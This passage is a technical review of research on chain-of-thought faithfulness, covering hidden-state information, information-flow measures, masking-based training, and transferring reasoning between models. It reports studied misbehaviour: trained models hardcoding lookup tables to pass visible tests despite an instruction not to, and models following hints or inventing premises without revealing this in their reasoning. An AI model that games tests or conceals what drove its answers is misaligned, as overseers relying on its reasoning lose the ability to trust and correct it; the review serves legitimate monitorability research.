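A model's internal states for ordinary words can also carry information from text that is later masked. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in blocks, summarize each block and then continue with the block masked. On 30 competition problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 66.1% to 50.8% when they recomputed the states of each summary without its block, although the procedure for writing the summaries was the same. Some of the drop may have occurred because the model had trained with the original kind of state and the recomputed kind was unfamiliar. The experiment also masked earlier reasoning rather than the question, which stayed visible throughout.

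A second experiment avoids the problem of unfamiliar states. Kontonis and colleagues inserted a random five-digit passcode into a block whose summary was unrelated to the passcode. A small network trained on the summary's states recovered 60 to 70% of the digits, compared with 10% for guessing. It recovered 23 to 27% from the next summary, which the model had produced after losing access to the block. The experiment shows that the states contain information about the passcode, but not that the model uses it.

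Other evidence is harder to interpret. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) copied the state of a single reasoning token into a run where the model had to answer a GSM8K problem immediately. For 99.5% of problems, at least one such copy led Llama 3.1 8B to the right answer, compared with 8.7% when it answered without reasoning. But they tried every token at about half of the network's layers, so each problem had many chances to succeed. The question was still visible in the receiving run, and the copied state often made the model write out steps, so the state may have acted more as a signal to start reasoning than as a store of the answer. In a follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), adjusting one state per question made the model reason in far fewer tokens,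 which fits that interpretation.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that inserting a fixed, meaningless sequence before the answer, such as a list of animals, raised accuracy on simple synthetic tasks by up to 13 points. In one multiplication test, Qwen3-235B kept the benefit even when a mask prevented the inserted tokens from attending to anything before them, so some of the gain did not come from storing the question in those tokens.

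How much the states matter seems to depend on whether the words already determine the answer. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images, blocking attention to the image from both the reasoning tokens and the answer. When the written reasoning ended with its conclusion, the block changed at most 0.2% of answers in three models. With the conclusion removed, it changed 2.1 to 9.0% in seven models, compared with 27 to 54% when there was no reasoning.

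### Three properties and their measures

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) define reasoning as faithful when everything in the prompt that affects the answer passes through the reasoning text. They split this definition into three requirements, writing $P$ for the prompt, which contains the question, $C$ for the reasoning text and $A$ for the answer.

Sufficiency means that the conditional entropy $H(A \mid C)$ is low, so little uncertainty about the answer $A$ remains once the text $C$ is known. The entropy is one bit if the text leaves two options equally likely, and zero if it determines the answer.

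Completeness means that the prompt adds almost nothing once the text is known:

$$I(P; A \mid C) = H(A \mid C) - H(A \mid P, C) \approx 0.$$

If the text leaves two options open and the question decides between them, the prompt adds one bit and the text is incomplete.

Necessity means that the answer depends causally on the text, so changing the text changes the answer. Establishing it requires an intervention, whereas the other two properties can be established by reading transcripts.

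The three properties are not quite logically independent, contrary to what Jia and colleagues say. The prompt can't remove more uncertainty about the answer than the text leaves, so a text that fully determines the answer is automatically complete. If a model takes its answer from a hint and writes a derivation ending in that answer without mentioning the hint, the text determines the answer, so both $H(A \mid C)$ and $I(P; A \mid C)$ are zero. The definitions therefore miss a hint that influences the text without being mentioned, though they detect one that changes the answer without changing the text.

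To measure sufficiency, they give the text to another model and compute the entropy of its answers. For the other two properties they have a pair of measures each. One pair uses masks and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that penalizes drift in Markovian training:

$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid C)\big), \qquad \text{KL-Nec} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\big).$$

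KL-DE measures how much the answer shifts when the mask blocks the prompt, and KL-Nec how much it shifts when the mask blocks the text. The other pair uses gradients. Let $g_t$ be the size of the change in the answer's loss for a tiny change in the input at token $t$. Then

$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{\sum_{t \in P} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t}, \qquad \text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{\sum_{t \in C} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t}.$$

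If the gradient sizes add up to 6 over the prompt, 12 over the reasoning text and 2 over the answer, Grad-DE is 0.3 and Grad-Nec is 0.6. An advantage of Grad-DE over KL-DE is that the gradient at a prompt token includes that token's influence through the states of the reasoning tokens, whereas the mask in KL-DE blocks only the direct path. A weakness is that both shares depend on length, so a longer reasoning text can raise Grad-Nec without any single step mattering more.

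Jia and colleagues checked the measures on two models, using difficult science questions where adding a hint had changed the model's answer. According to a panel of four language models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen first, but KL-Nec ranked it second because hiding the text changed Qwen's answers less.

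They attribute this inversion to an unspecified bias in KL-Nec. One plausible source is the hint, which stays in the prompt when the mask hides the text. A model that wrote "the hint suggests B, so B" can still use the hint to answer B, and KL-Nec then counts its text as unnecessary. KL-Nec measures whether the model *could* have reached the answer without the text, not whether it did. The check is weak in any case, because with only two models to rank, a meaningless measure would get the order right half the time.

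### Changing the update instead of the reward

Jia and colleagues then tried to train models towards these properties with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question. The model still generates its attempts with the question fully visible, and the rewards are the same as usual. Only the calculation that updates the weights is different.

| Method | What changes in the update | Can the answer attend to the question? |
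|---|---|---|
| Update mask | Attention from answer to question is zero | No, but only during the update |
| Gradient mask | Attention works normally, but no gradient passes through it | Yes |
| CoT Gradient | Only the positions of reasoning tokens contribute to the weight changes | Yes |
| FACT | The question's representation receives a small disturbance, chosen to raise the loss | Yes |

Only the update mask blocks attention from the answer to the question, and only during the update. The gradient mask keeps training from directly strengthening that path but leaves it open. With CoT Gradient, the network computes the same answers as before but learns only from what happens at the reasoning tokens. FACT, short for Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training, makes the question less reliable during the update, which encourages the model to use the reasoning text. All four finished models can therefore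 still answer from the question.

When the answer can't attend to the question, the loss falls if the reasoning tokens hold the missing information, whether in their words or only in their states. The update mask may therefore also reward storing the information only in the states, which Mu's group wanted but a person checking the reasoning would not. Jia and colleagues did not test whether the words held the information or only the states did.

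**Hinted arithmetic.** The researchers trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on arithmetic problems with a line such as "A Stanford professor guessed 42." The guess was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses while rarely mentioning them. All four methods made the guess appear in the reasoning much more often. CoT Gradient also gave clearly better accuracy when the guess was wrong, although most methods levelled off near 75% overall accuracy, the same as always copying the guess.

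The count of mentions includes any text that contains the guessed number, whether the text solves the problem and the guess happens to be right or the text only copies the guess as its final line. Jia and colleagues therefore also changed the number, either in the prompt or in the reasoning, and compared the effects on the answer. With ordinary training, the prompt mattered more and more. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the reasoning mattered about as much as the prompt or more. This is better evidence that the model relies on the reasoning, although a model that copied its answer from the last line would show the same pattern.

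**Code repair.** Gemma 3 4B received a faulty program with several visible tests and was rewarded for passing them. An example prompt includes an instruction not to hardcode the test inputs. All the trained models hardcoded them anyway, submitting a lookup table that returned the expected output for each visible test. They passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones.

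After ordinary training, the reasoning almost never contained the lookup table. It often did after training with CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT, and the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma behaved the same way. The gradient mask did not have this effect. CoT Gradient worked best even though it lets the answer attend to the question, so the improvement cannot depend on blocking that attention.

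The cheating became visible in the reasoning but no less common. It was visible only in a limited sense, because the reasoning in the published examples contains a description of ordinary bugs, followed by a supposed correction and then the table itself. A reviewer could also have found that table in the submitted program. The result would be more useful on tasks where the final answer does not reveal the shortcut.

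The last experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DAPO-Math, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, without hints and added wrong hints only at test time. CoT Gradient was as accurate as ordinary training on problems without hints, and both models followed wrong hints about equally often. Ordinary training made the model less and less likely to mention a hint it had followed. With CoT Gradient, the rate of explicit acknowledgement stayed steady, and the rate on a looser measure of mentions settled around 90%.

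Jia and colleagues could not run either mask in this experiment because the text was too long. Their masks store a value for every pair of tokens, so the memory they need grows with the square of the length. The masks had run on the larger 12-billion-parameter Gemma, but there the prompt and response together had at most 2,816 tokens. The limit here was 11,024, which means about 15 times as many pairs. Because neither mask was used, the unchanged accuracy on ordinary problems does not show how blocking would have affected it.

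### CASE: a mask that stays on when the model answers

*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies the mask at inference. Before that, it fine-tunes the model on four sets of examples so that the model learns to take its answer from the reasoning text. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the reasoning in these examples.

| Training set | Question | Reasoning | Answer | What the loss covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
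| Ordinary | Original | Leads to the correct answer | Correct | Reasoning and answer |
| Counterfactual | Original | Leads to a different answer | That different answer | Answer only |
| Misleading | Original plus a wrong hint | Same as in the ordinary set | Correct | Answer only |
| Emptied | Removed | Same as in the ordinary set | Correct | Answer only |

With primes for the altered versions and $\varnothing$ for the missing question, the loss is the average of

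$$-\log p(r \mid q) - \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a' \mid q, r') - \log p(a \mid q', r) - \log p(a \mid \varnothing, r).$$

The counterfactual set trains the model to give a wrong answer if the reasoning leads to one. This is the opposite of the fault Zhou and colleagues found in some likelihood rewards, which train a model to reach the correct answer despite faulty reasoning. The loss on the altered sets excludes the reasoning, so the model never learns to write the faulty arguments itself.

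When the trained model generates its answer, the mask blocks attention to the question at every layer. The answer options stay visible, as they did for the readers on CoS-E. On StrategyQA, the set of yes-or-no questions, Wang and colleagues mask only 80% of the question's tokens so that the model still has some information about what it must judge.

They score faithfulness with four tests on 500 questions per benchmark. The filler test replaces the reasoning with dots and counts changed answers. The early-answering test cuts the text off after each sentence and measures how soon the model settles on its answer. A text swap substitutes reasoning for a different answer, and a question swap keeps the text but substitutes a question with a different answer. Only in the question swap is a changed answer a bad sign. The overall score, from 0 to 1, is the geometric mean

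$$\big(\text{filler} \times \text{early} \times \text{text swap} \times (1 - \text{question swap})\big)^{1/4}.$$

The table averages their results over Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Each cell gives accuracy first, then the faithfulness score.

| Benchmark | Untrained, no mask | Training only | Mask only | Training and mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 91.4%, 0.28 | 93.7%, 0.27 | 90.1%, 0.62 | 92.8%, 0.65 |
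| ARC-Challenge | 83.6%, 0.37 | 85.3%, 0.35 | 80.3%, 0.63 | 84.1%, 0.65 |
| StrategyQA | 65.2%, 0.59 | 70.8%, 0.58 | 65.3%, 0.67 | 72.5%, 0.72 |
| LogiQA (logic problems) | 41.0%, 0.60 | 49.9%, 0.58 | 42.0%, 0.70 | 50.1%, 0.72 |

Adding the mask to a trained model lowered accuracy by about one point on the two ARC sets and raised it slightly on the other two. On average, the difference was less than a tenth of a point. Without the training, the mask lowered ARC-Challenge accuracy by more than three points, so learning to answer from the text seems to help.

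Almost all of the gain in the faithfulness score comes from the mask. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed 4.2% of the untrained Llama's answers on ARC-Easy, 7.8% after training and 61.0% with the mask alone. Much of the gain is automatic because, as in Viteri and colleagues' tests with damaged text, a model that can't use the question has little left to work from once the reasoning is gone. Training had some effect of its own that isn't visible in the overall score. Swapping the question changed 35.8% of the untrained Llama's answers on ARC-Easy and 23.0% after training.

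### Masking compared with deletion

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their mask does not remove information already in the reasoning tokens' states. They treat that information as part of the reasoning, so by their definition the path from question to text to answer stays intact. This definition does not suit a person who relies on the written text, since nobody can read the states.

One of Wang and colleagues' results suggests that the reasoning tokens' states carried a good deal of information about the question on StrategyQA. They repeated the tests on Llama while varying how much of the question the mask covers. With the whole question masked, swapping it for another changed 65.0% of the answers, although the reasoning text was the same. Random variation alone could change at most 49%. Llama was right on 71.4% of the original questions, so if the swap had no effect, it would give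 the same right answer both times on at least $0.714^2$, or 51%, of them. Some information about the new question must therefore have reached the answer, most likely through the reasoning tokens' states, which the model recomputes with attention to the new question. Wang and colleagues suggest only that heavy masking makes it hard for the model to keep track of the statement it must judge.

The same test shows almost no hidden influence on the ARC sets. Swapping the question changed 0.2% of the masked Llama's answers on ARC-Easy and 0.8% on ARC-Challenge. The reasoning text for ARC questions often points to an option. In one example, the question asks which surface change is most closely related to the water cycle, and the text discusses "deposition of sediments", which is option A. Reasoning about a yes-or-no question can list relevant facts without stating the verdict, which leaves more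 room for the hidden states to influence the answer.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues directly compare the mask with deleting the question. They had the same trained Llama write its reasoning, then removed the question and had it answer from that text.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with the mask | Accuracy after deletion | Question swap, mask | Question swap, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 94.4% | 93.8% | 0.2% | 20.2% |
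| ARC-Challenge | 86.8% | 85.6% | 0.8% | 18.0% |

They conclude that masking is better on both accuracy and faithfulness, and they attribute this to the states it preserves. The accuracy gaps are three and six questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. Information about the question is also unlikely to explain them. If states formed under the right question had corrected those answers, states formed under a different question should have made a similar number wrong, but the swap changed only one answer on ARC-Easy and four on ARC-Challenge. The model might perform better with a masked prompt than with one that has a piece missing, although training on the emptied set had prepared it for the missing piece.

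The faithfulness figures for deletion look wrong. Once the question is deleted, replacing it with another can't affect the answer, so any change must come from random sampling, which made almost no difference under the mask. Yet the table lists changes of 20.2% and 18.0%, close to the 23.0% and 18.8% for the same model with the question visible. Wang and colleagues may have left the question in place for some of these tests. Whatever the cause, the figures aren't evidence that masking is more faithful than deletion, which removes both the direct path and the hidden one.

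Applying the experiment that Kontonis and colleagues ran on their summaries to the reasoning text would separate the two explanations. It would keep the mask and the exact words of the reasoning but recompute the states without the question. If accuracy fell, the states had been supplying information that the words lacked. StrategyQA would be the most informative dataset for this test, but Wang and colleagues made their comparison only on the ARC sets. Markovian training avoids the issue by deleting the question during training as well.

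## Giving one model's reasoning to another model

A model's internal states can hold information that its written reasoning leaves out. One way to test for this is to give the reasoning text, without those states, to a second model. If the text contains the reasoning, the second model should reach the same answer. Viteri and colleagues used this test to look for private codes, and REMUL and RLTR turned it into a training reward. Other groups have measured how well the reasoning of ordinary models transfers.

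In the main studies, the reader model also gets the question, so a matching answer does not by itself show that the reasoning text is sufficient. The reader may have worked out the answer from the question or copied it from the text.

Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) argue in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer* that matching wrong answers are better evidence that a model used the reasoning it was given than matching right answers are. Two models that can both solve a problem on their own will agree whatever the text contains. But if the first model has to add 17, 25, 8, 40 and 36, leaves out the 8 and gets 118, a second model that reads its reasoning and also answers 118 probably took the mistake from the text. This isn't certain, because models with similar training may make the same mistake independently.

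### Agreement on medical calculations

In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) exchanged reasoning among five models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. They used 100 problems from MedCalc-Bench, where a model calculates a clinical value from a patient's notes, and 100 examples from Instruction Induction, where a model sees five pairs of inputs and outputs and has to write the instruction that connects them. Before one model's reasoning was given to another, OpenAI's o4-mini removed any sentence that stated the answer.

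Giving the models the same reasoning text raised their agreement on MedCalc-Bench from 25% to 66%. On Instruction Induction, where agreement is a similarity score instead of an exact match, it rose from 54% to 62%.

Much of the agreement on MedCalc-Bench was on wrong answers. With any of the shared texts, the five models were right at most 41% of the time on average, so pairs of models agreed on the right answer in at most 41% of comparisons. At least a quarter of all comparisons must have been matching mistakes. Poor text also made stronger models less accurate. GPT-OSS-20B was right on 45% of the problems with no reasoning text but on only 24% with text from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so it evidently used the text.

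Pal and colleagues also ran the transplants with the stated answers left in. The comparison is most informative for Nemotron 1.5B, the smallest reader, shown here with the next smallest, OpenThinker-7B.

| Source of the text | Nemotron 1.5B, full text | Nemotron 1.5B, answers removed | OpenThinker-7B, full text | OpenThinker-7B, answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39% | 26% | 40% | 44% |
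| QwQ-32B | 41% | 34% | 40% | 37% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 38% | 31% | 40% | 40% |

With no text, Nemotron scored 10% and OpenThinker 18%. Removing the answers from the text lowered Nemotron's score by 7 to 13 points, so it had probably been copying some of them. OpenThinker's score barely fell, presumably because it could finish the calculations itself. Differences of a few points mean little with 100 problems, but Nemotron's score fell with all three writers. It was still far above the 10% it scored with no text, which suggests that the remaining text contained a good deal of useful work.

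The same group tested how reinforcement learning affects transfer. They trained two small models on MedCalc-Bench and gave the five readers the text each model wrote before and after training.

| Writer | Writer's own accuracy | Readers' accuracy from its text | Readers' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before | 11% | 30% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, after | 18% | 29% | 39% |
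| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, before | 12% | 25% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, after | 45% | 44% | 46% |

Training the DeepSeek model made readers of its text agree with each other much more often, but it did not make them more accurate. The starting figure of 11% is odd because it is well below the 25% baseline, even though the readers were about as accurate as they are with no text. Part of the rise may only mean that the untrained model's text was unusually confusing.

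Pal and colleagues asked 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare to rate reasoning from four sources, using ten MedCalc-Bench problems. Text that produced more agreement between models also got higher ratings for clarity and ease of following. However, four sources are too few to establish a trend, and the significance tests count 375 pairs of ratings for each comparison, many more than 15 people who each saw five examples could independently supply. The study also measured only plausibility, because participants rated the explanations without having to work out an answer from them, which many lacked the medical knowledge to do. Their ratings did not always match how useful the text was to models. Participants found GPT-OSS-20B's text much less clear than DAPO-Qwen-32B's, although models given the text did about equally well with both.

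### Revealing the text a tenth at a time

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a reasoning text becomes useful to another model. Three stronger models wrote the reasoning and four weaker ones read it. Cheng and colleagues split each text into ten parts and gave the reader the question with the first part, then with the first two, and so on up to the whole text. In one condition the reader had to answer at once, and in the other it could continue the reasoning first.

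When given the complete text, the readers came within half a point of the writers' accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are integers from 0 to 999. They did equally well on MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options. On ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about who lives in which house and owns what, the gap was 3.6 points. This looks like a successful transfer of reasoning, since the readers solved only 16 to 46% of the AIME problems by themselves, compared with 70 to 84% for the writers.

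Most of it was copying, at least on AIME. When the readers had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the text stated the answer. (This and the similar figures below cover cases where the writer was right and the reader was right at least once.) The four readers' accuracy also rose almost in step, although their abilities differed widely. The 94.5% is probably a little too high, because Cheng and colleagues counted any appearance of the right number as a statement of the answer, even when an early step happened to involve 25 and the answer was also 25.

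On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of first correct forced answers came before the text stated the answer. The readers' scores already differed before they received any text, which suggests that some of these answers came from their own knowledge. Lucky guesses also inflate the figure, because a reader that switches between ten options gets another chance to hit the right one each time the text grows, whereas a lucky guess among 1,000 integers is very unlikely. The figure is further inflated because the model that looked for stated answers ignored hints and partial eliminations, so a text could have ruled out eight options and still counted as not giving the answer.

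A ZebraLogic answer is a grid with many components. Readers that had to answer immediately first got the whole grid right after the text had stated, on average, 82.8% of the components. The rest may have been easy to fill in. For example, if a puzzle has five houses and the text places four of the five people, the fifth must live in the remaining house.

The results changed when readers could continue the reasoning themselves. On AIME, 88.11% of first successes came before the answer appeared in the text. On ZebraLogic, readers needed only 37.7% of the components. Some of these successes were on problems the readers could solve anyway, so Cheng and colleagues examined 494 partial AIME texts that did not yet contain the answer, on problems the reader had failed without them. Another model classified the texts by their main contribution. In 235 it was an approach, such as a way to set up the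 equations, and in 234 it was progress through the derivation. A manual check agreed with 42 of 50 labels. Partial reasoning can help another model, but the reader's answer here also depended on the remaining steps, which it wrote itself.

Cheng and colleagues also tried stopping the writer when the readers agreed. When all four readers had to answer at once on AIME, about a third of their first unanimous answers came before the text had stated the correct one. Stopping at the first unanimous answer gave an accuracy 12 points below the writers' own. When the readers had to agree on the same answer again after one more part of the text, 92% of the agreements came after the correct answer appeared, and accuracy was 1.5 points above the writers'. Models can therefore agree on an answer that the text has not yet reached, which is a reason for caution about Pal's agreement figures.

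### Whose reasoning helps weaker models

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) compared 12 writer models using 84,396 reasoning texts. The problems came from MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and the LSAT (the US law school admission test). Two weak readers, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, received progressively longer pieces of correct solutions and tried to finish them. A writer's "transfer utility" is the readers' average accuracy over all the lengths. For example, if the readers scored 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the text, the transfer utility would be 47.5%.

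According to the abstract, the best-performing writers rank lowest. The full ranking is more mixed, as this selection shows.

| Writer | Its own accuracy | Rank for transfer, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 |

The claim fits the two GPT-OSS models but not Kimi-K2-Thinking or DeepSeek-R1, which were nearly as accurate. The overall rank correlation between accuracy and transfer was fairly weak, at −0.39.

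Length mattered more, with a correlation of 0.68, possibly because models that write long texts often reach an answer midway and spend the rest checking it. A reader then finds the answer in half of the pieces, whereas in a short text it appears only in the last few. Roytburg and colleagues tested for this by recalculating the scores from only the pieces that ended before the right answer first appeared. The new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.84 on average, and between 0.61 and 0.92 in individual comparisons. So stated answers explain some of the ranking but probably not most of it.

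They also had weak models judge whether a solution was correct. On MATH, when a weak model flagged a solution as wrong, it was more often right if the solution's writer had high transfer utility. GPT-OSS-120B again did poorly. On problems that most writers got wrong, the checker's combined precision and recall score was 0.47 for its solutions, compared with 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1's. On GPQA, no positive relationship remained after they accounted for length. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that checkers lack the scientific facts they need, and that a text that is easy to continue can't make up for this.

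### How much is specific to the writer

If reasoning text describes the problem, it should help predict other models' answers about as well as those of the model that wrote it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested something close to this with passages from Wikipedia. GPT-5-mini had to predict how a model would answer a second question about a passage. It always received the passage, both questions and the model's answer to the first one, and in some runs it also received the model's reasoning for that answer. This is not a strict transplant of reasoning between models, because GPT-5-mini was predicting the answer to a different question from the one the reasoning addressed.

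Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 24.0 points for Llama 3 8B, 22.3 for Qwen2.5 7B and 18.4 for Mistral 7B. Explanations that the models wrote after answering added only three to five points. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models, the average gain was 18.2 points. They compare this with Llama's 24.0 and conclude that the reasoning is partly specific to the model.

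That comparison exaggerates the difference, because it also changes which model GPT-5-mini has to predict. Qwen's and Mistral's own reasoning produced an average gain of 20.3 points, and replacing it with Llama's reduced the gain by only about two points. The useful content was mostly about the passage. In one example, the reasoning included the observation that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. GPT-5-mini then correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office opened. Any model that read the passage carefully could have made that observation.

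### Controls for a stricter transplant

Giving one model's reasoning to another can test whether the reasoning is enough to predict the answer, as long as the second model has no other way to get the answer. Ensuring this takes several controls at once, because each one rules out a different alternative.

Removing every stated answer from the reasoning rules out copying, but removing only the last line does not, because the answer can appear earlier. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), the right answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in about 36% of solutions to a set of mathematics problems. The share was 45 to 49% for models trained on reasoning whose writer had seen the answer in advance. Some of these appearances may be coincidences, since an answer like 2 can turn up anywhere.

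An older approach, Hase and colleagues' leakage-adjusted simulatability, leaves the stated answers in the text and adjusts for them. As *REV* (2022) describes it, the method measures how much the text improves a reader's accuracy, separately for texts that leak the answer and texts that don't, and averages the two gains. If the gain is 40 points with leaks and 4 without, the score is 22. *RORA* (2024) points out that the score is undefined when every text leaks, which is usually the case for chains of thought that end in an answer.

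Aggarwal's results show why it matters to report exactly what the reader received. On GSM8K, the reader Gemma2-2B reached the writer's answer 96% of the time. Yet on problems that all the writers solved and Gemma2-2B failed when working alone, the writers' text led it to the right answer only 64% of the time. The two figures can't come from the same text and prompt, because the second implies disagreement on at least 285 of the 1,319 problems, or 22%, while the first implies only 4%. The text may have included the final answer in the first test but not in the second.

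Removing the question prevents the model reading the reasoning from using it to fill in missing facts. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), a judge model receives a reasoning text and the valid option letters, without the question, and names the option the text arrived at. When adversarial pressure first made Qwen3-32B change its answer, its reasoning still arrived at the correct option about half the time. However, the judge can rely on a conclusion stated in the text, so this method measures what the text concludes, not whether the steps are enough to get there.

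A control with no reasoning text rules out success from prior knowledge or from a habit of choosing certain options. This control matters more as models improve. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gave partial reasoning to Jev, a model that picks an option without writing anything. Across five multiple-choice benchmarks, Jev scored 68.0% from the question alone, while the seven models that wrote the reasoning scored 76.9% when they finished it. On MMLU-Pro the figures were 84.5% and 86.1%, so almost none of the accuracy there could be attributed to the text. If the experiment deletes the question, the control should still include whatever else the reader normally gets, such as the answer options.

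The same control can show that a text lowers accuracy. In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B continue mathematics solutions that a 70-billion-parameter Llama had begun. The smaller model was right 47.8% of the time when it worked alone, but only 42.2% of the time when it continued from roughly the first quarter of the larger model's text.

Even with the question deleted, a strong reader may be able to recover it, because models often begin by restating the problem. If a text opens with "We need to add 17, 25, 8, 40 and 36", a capable reader can answer 126 even if every later step is nonsense. To prevent this, the reader should be able to carry out one step but not solve the whole problem, such as a model that can add 36 to 90 but can't add five numbers at once. A reader that can't carry out single steps will fail on good reasoning too, so a reader's failures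 are informative only if it succeeds on derivations that a person has checked and found complete.

Comparing the reader's accuracy on prefixes of different lengths shows which part of the text it uses. If accuracy stays at the no-text level until one late sentence and then jumps, the reader is probably relying on a conclusion that the removal step missed. If the reader follows the steps, accuracy should rise as the prefix leaves fewer steps to work out. The reader has to answer immediately, since otherwise it can work out the missing steps itself. Reporting accuracy at every length is also better than reporting the first length at which the reader answers correctly, because that measure gives a guessing reader several chances to be right.

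## Whether the restriction makes the stated steps the explanation of the answer

A text bottleneck guarantees only that changing the question cannot change the answer if the reasoning text stays the same. This follows from the design, so it holds however accurate the answer predictor is. The guarantee covers only the inputs withheld from the predictor. On CoS-E, the predictor still saw the answer options, so the guarantee applied only between questions with the same options. A predictor that keeps the internal states from the writing stage has no such guarantee.

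Because the predictor sees only the reasoning text $R$, anything the answer $A$ reveals about the question $Q$ must be in that text, so $I(Q; A) \le I(Q; R)$. To choose correctly every time among four equally likely options, the predictor needs two bits of information about the question. A single letter naming the option, such as C, can supply those bits as well as a page of reasoning can.

The guarantee covers only the link from text to answer. It doesn't cover how the writer arrived at the text, whether the reader used the steps, whether the wording carries a signal apart from its meaning, or what the reader added from its own knowledge.

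### An answer that comes before the steps

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives an invented example in which a reviewer enjoyed a film about the history of Iran and was disappointed only that it was so short. A selector wrongly treats the review as negative because "Iran" tended to appear in negative reviews. The selector has also learned to imitate the words people highlight, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason to dislike a film, so it passes on "disappointed". The reader sees only that word, which has its ordinary meaning, and answers "negative". But if the film had been about Hawaii, the system would have answered "positive".

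Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe how to build such a system in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*. Like the selector that Hsia's group built, theirs starts from an ordinary classifier's prediction and keeps the three words that best fit it. They then train a single network to imitate both the classifier and the word selection. The result looks like any other selector and reader, and its extracts look sensible, but the decision still comes from a classifier that nobody understands. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a system with an unexplained selector is itself unexplained.

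They compare the extract to the list of numbers that an image classifier computes just before its output. The output depends only on these numbers, but people don't accept them as an explanation because they don't know how the network produced them. The comparison rightly shows that a bottleneck explains nothing by itself, but it is less fair to text, which people can at least read and check.

Zheng and colleagues also tested how well people can predict a selector. They replaced one word in a film-review sentence with a near-synonym, such as "piece" with "slice", and looked at cases where the system's prediction stayed the same. The more accurate of their two selectors still changed its selection about a third of the time, usually at a word other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning tried to match selections to sentences and got 45 of 80 pairs right, about what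 guessing would give. These selectors were clearly hard to understand, but that doesn't mean they determined the answer first, since a selector that only picked out evidence could also switch between two equally good words.

Models that write out full sentences can also settle on an answer early. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used a linear probe to predict five small models' eventual yes-or-no answers from their activations at the last token before the reasoning began. The probe ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case 81 to 100% of the time on questions about anachronisms, social behavior and sports, but only 69 to 88% of the time on logical deduction, where most of the models gained a lot from writing out their reasoning.

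Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the models wrote. When a model switched to the wrong answer, it sometimes invented a premise, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player. In other cases it stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach to flip models' decisions about whether to use a tool. This worked in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the new decision.

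All these models could see the question when they answered. A text bottleneck would address only one of the two faults that Cox and colleagues describe. If the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, a reader that works from the premises will reach a different answer. If the writer invents a premise, the reader will rely on it and reach the same answer as the writer. Rewarding the writer for the reader's success could therefore make invented premises more common than weak arguments. A fact-checker could catch many of the invented premises.

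Deleting the reasoning text doesn't reveal whether the answer came first, because a reader without the question has to guess in either case. The test must instead be run on the model that wrote the text. One way is to have the model answer immediately and compare that answer with the one it later argues for. Another is to change the suspected cause of the answer, such as by replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii". If the answer changes and the text never mentions the place, the text has left out something that affected the answer.

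### Predicting first and collecting evidence afterwards

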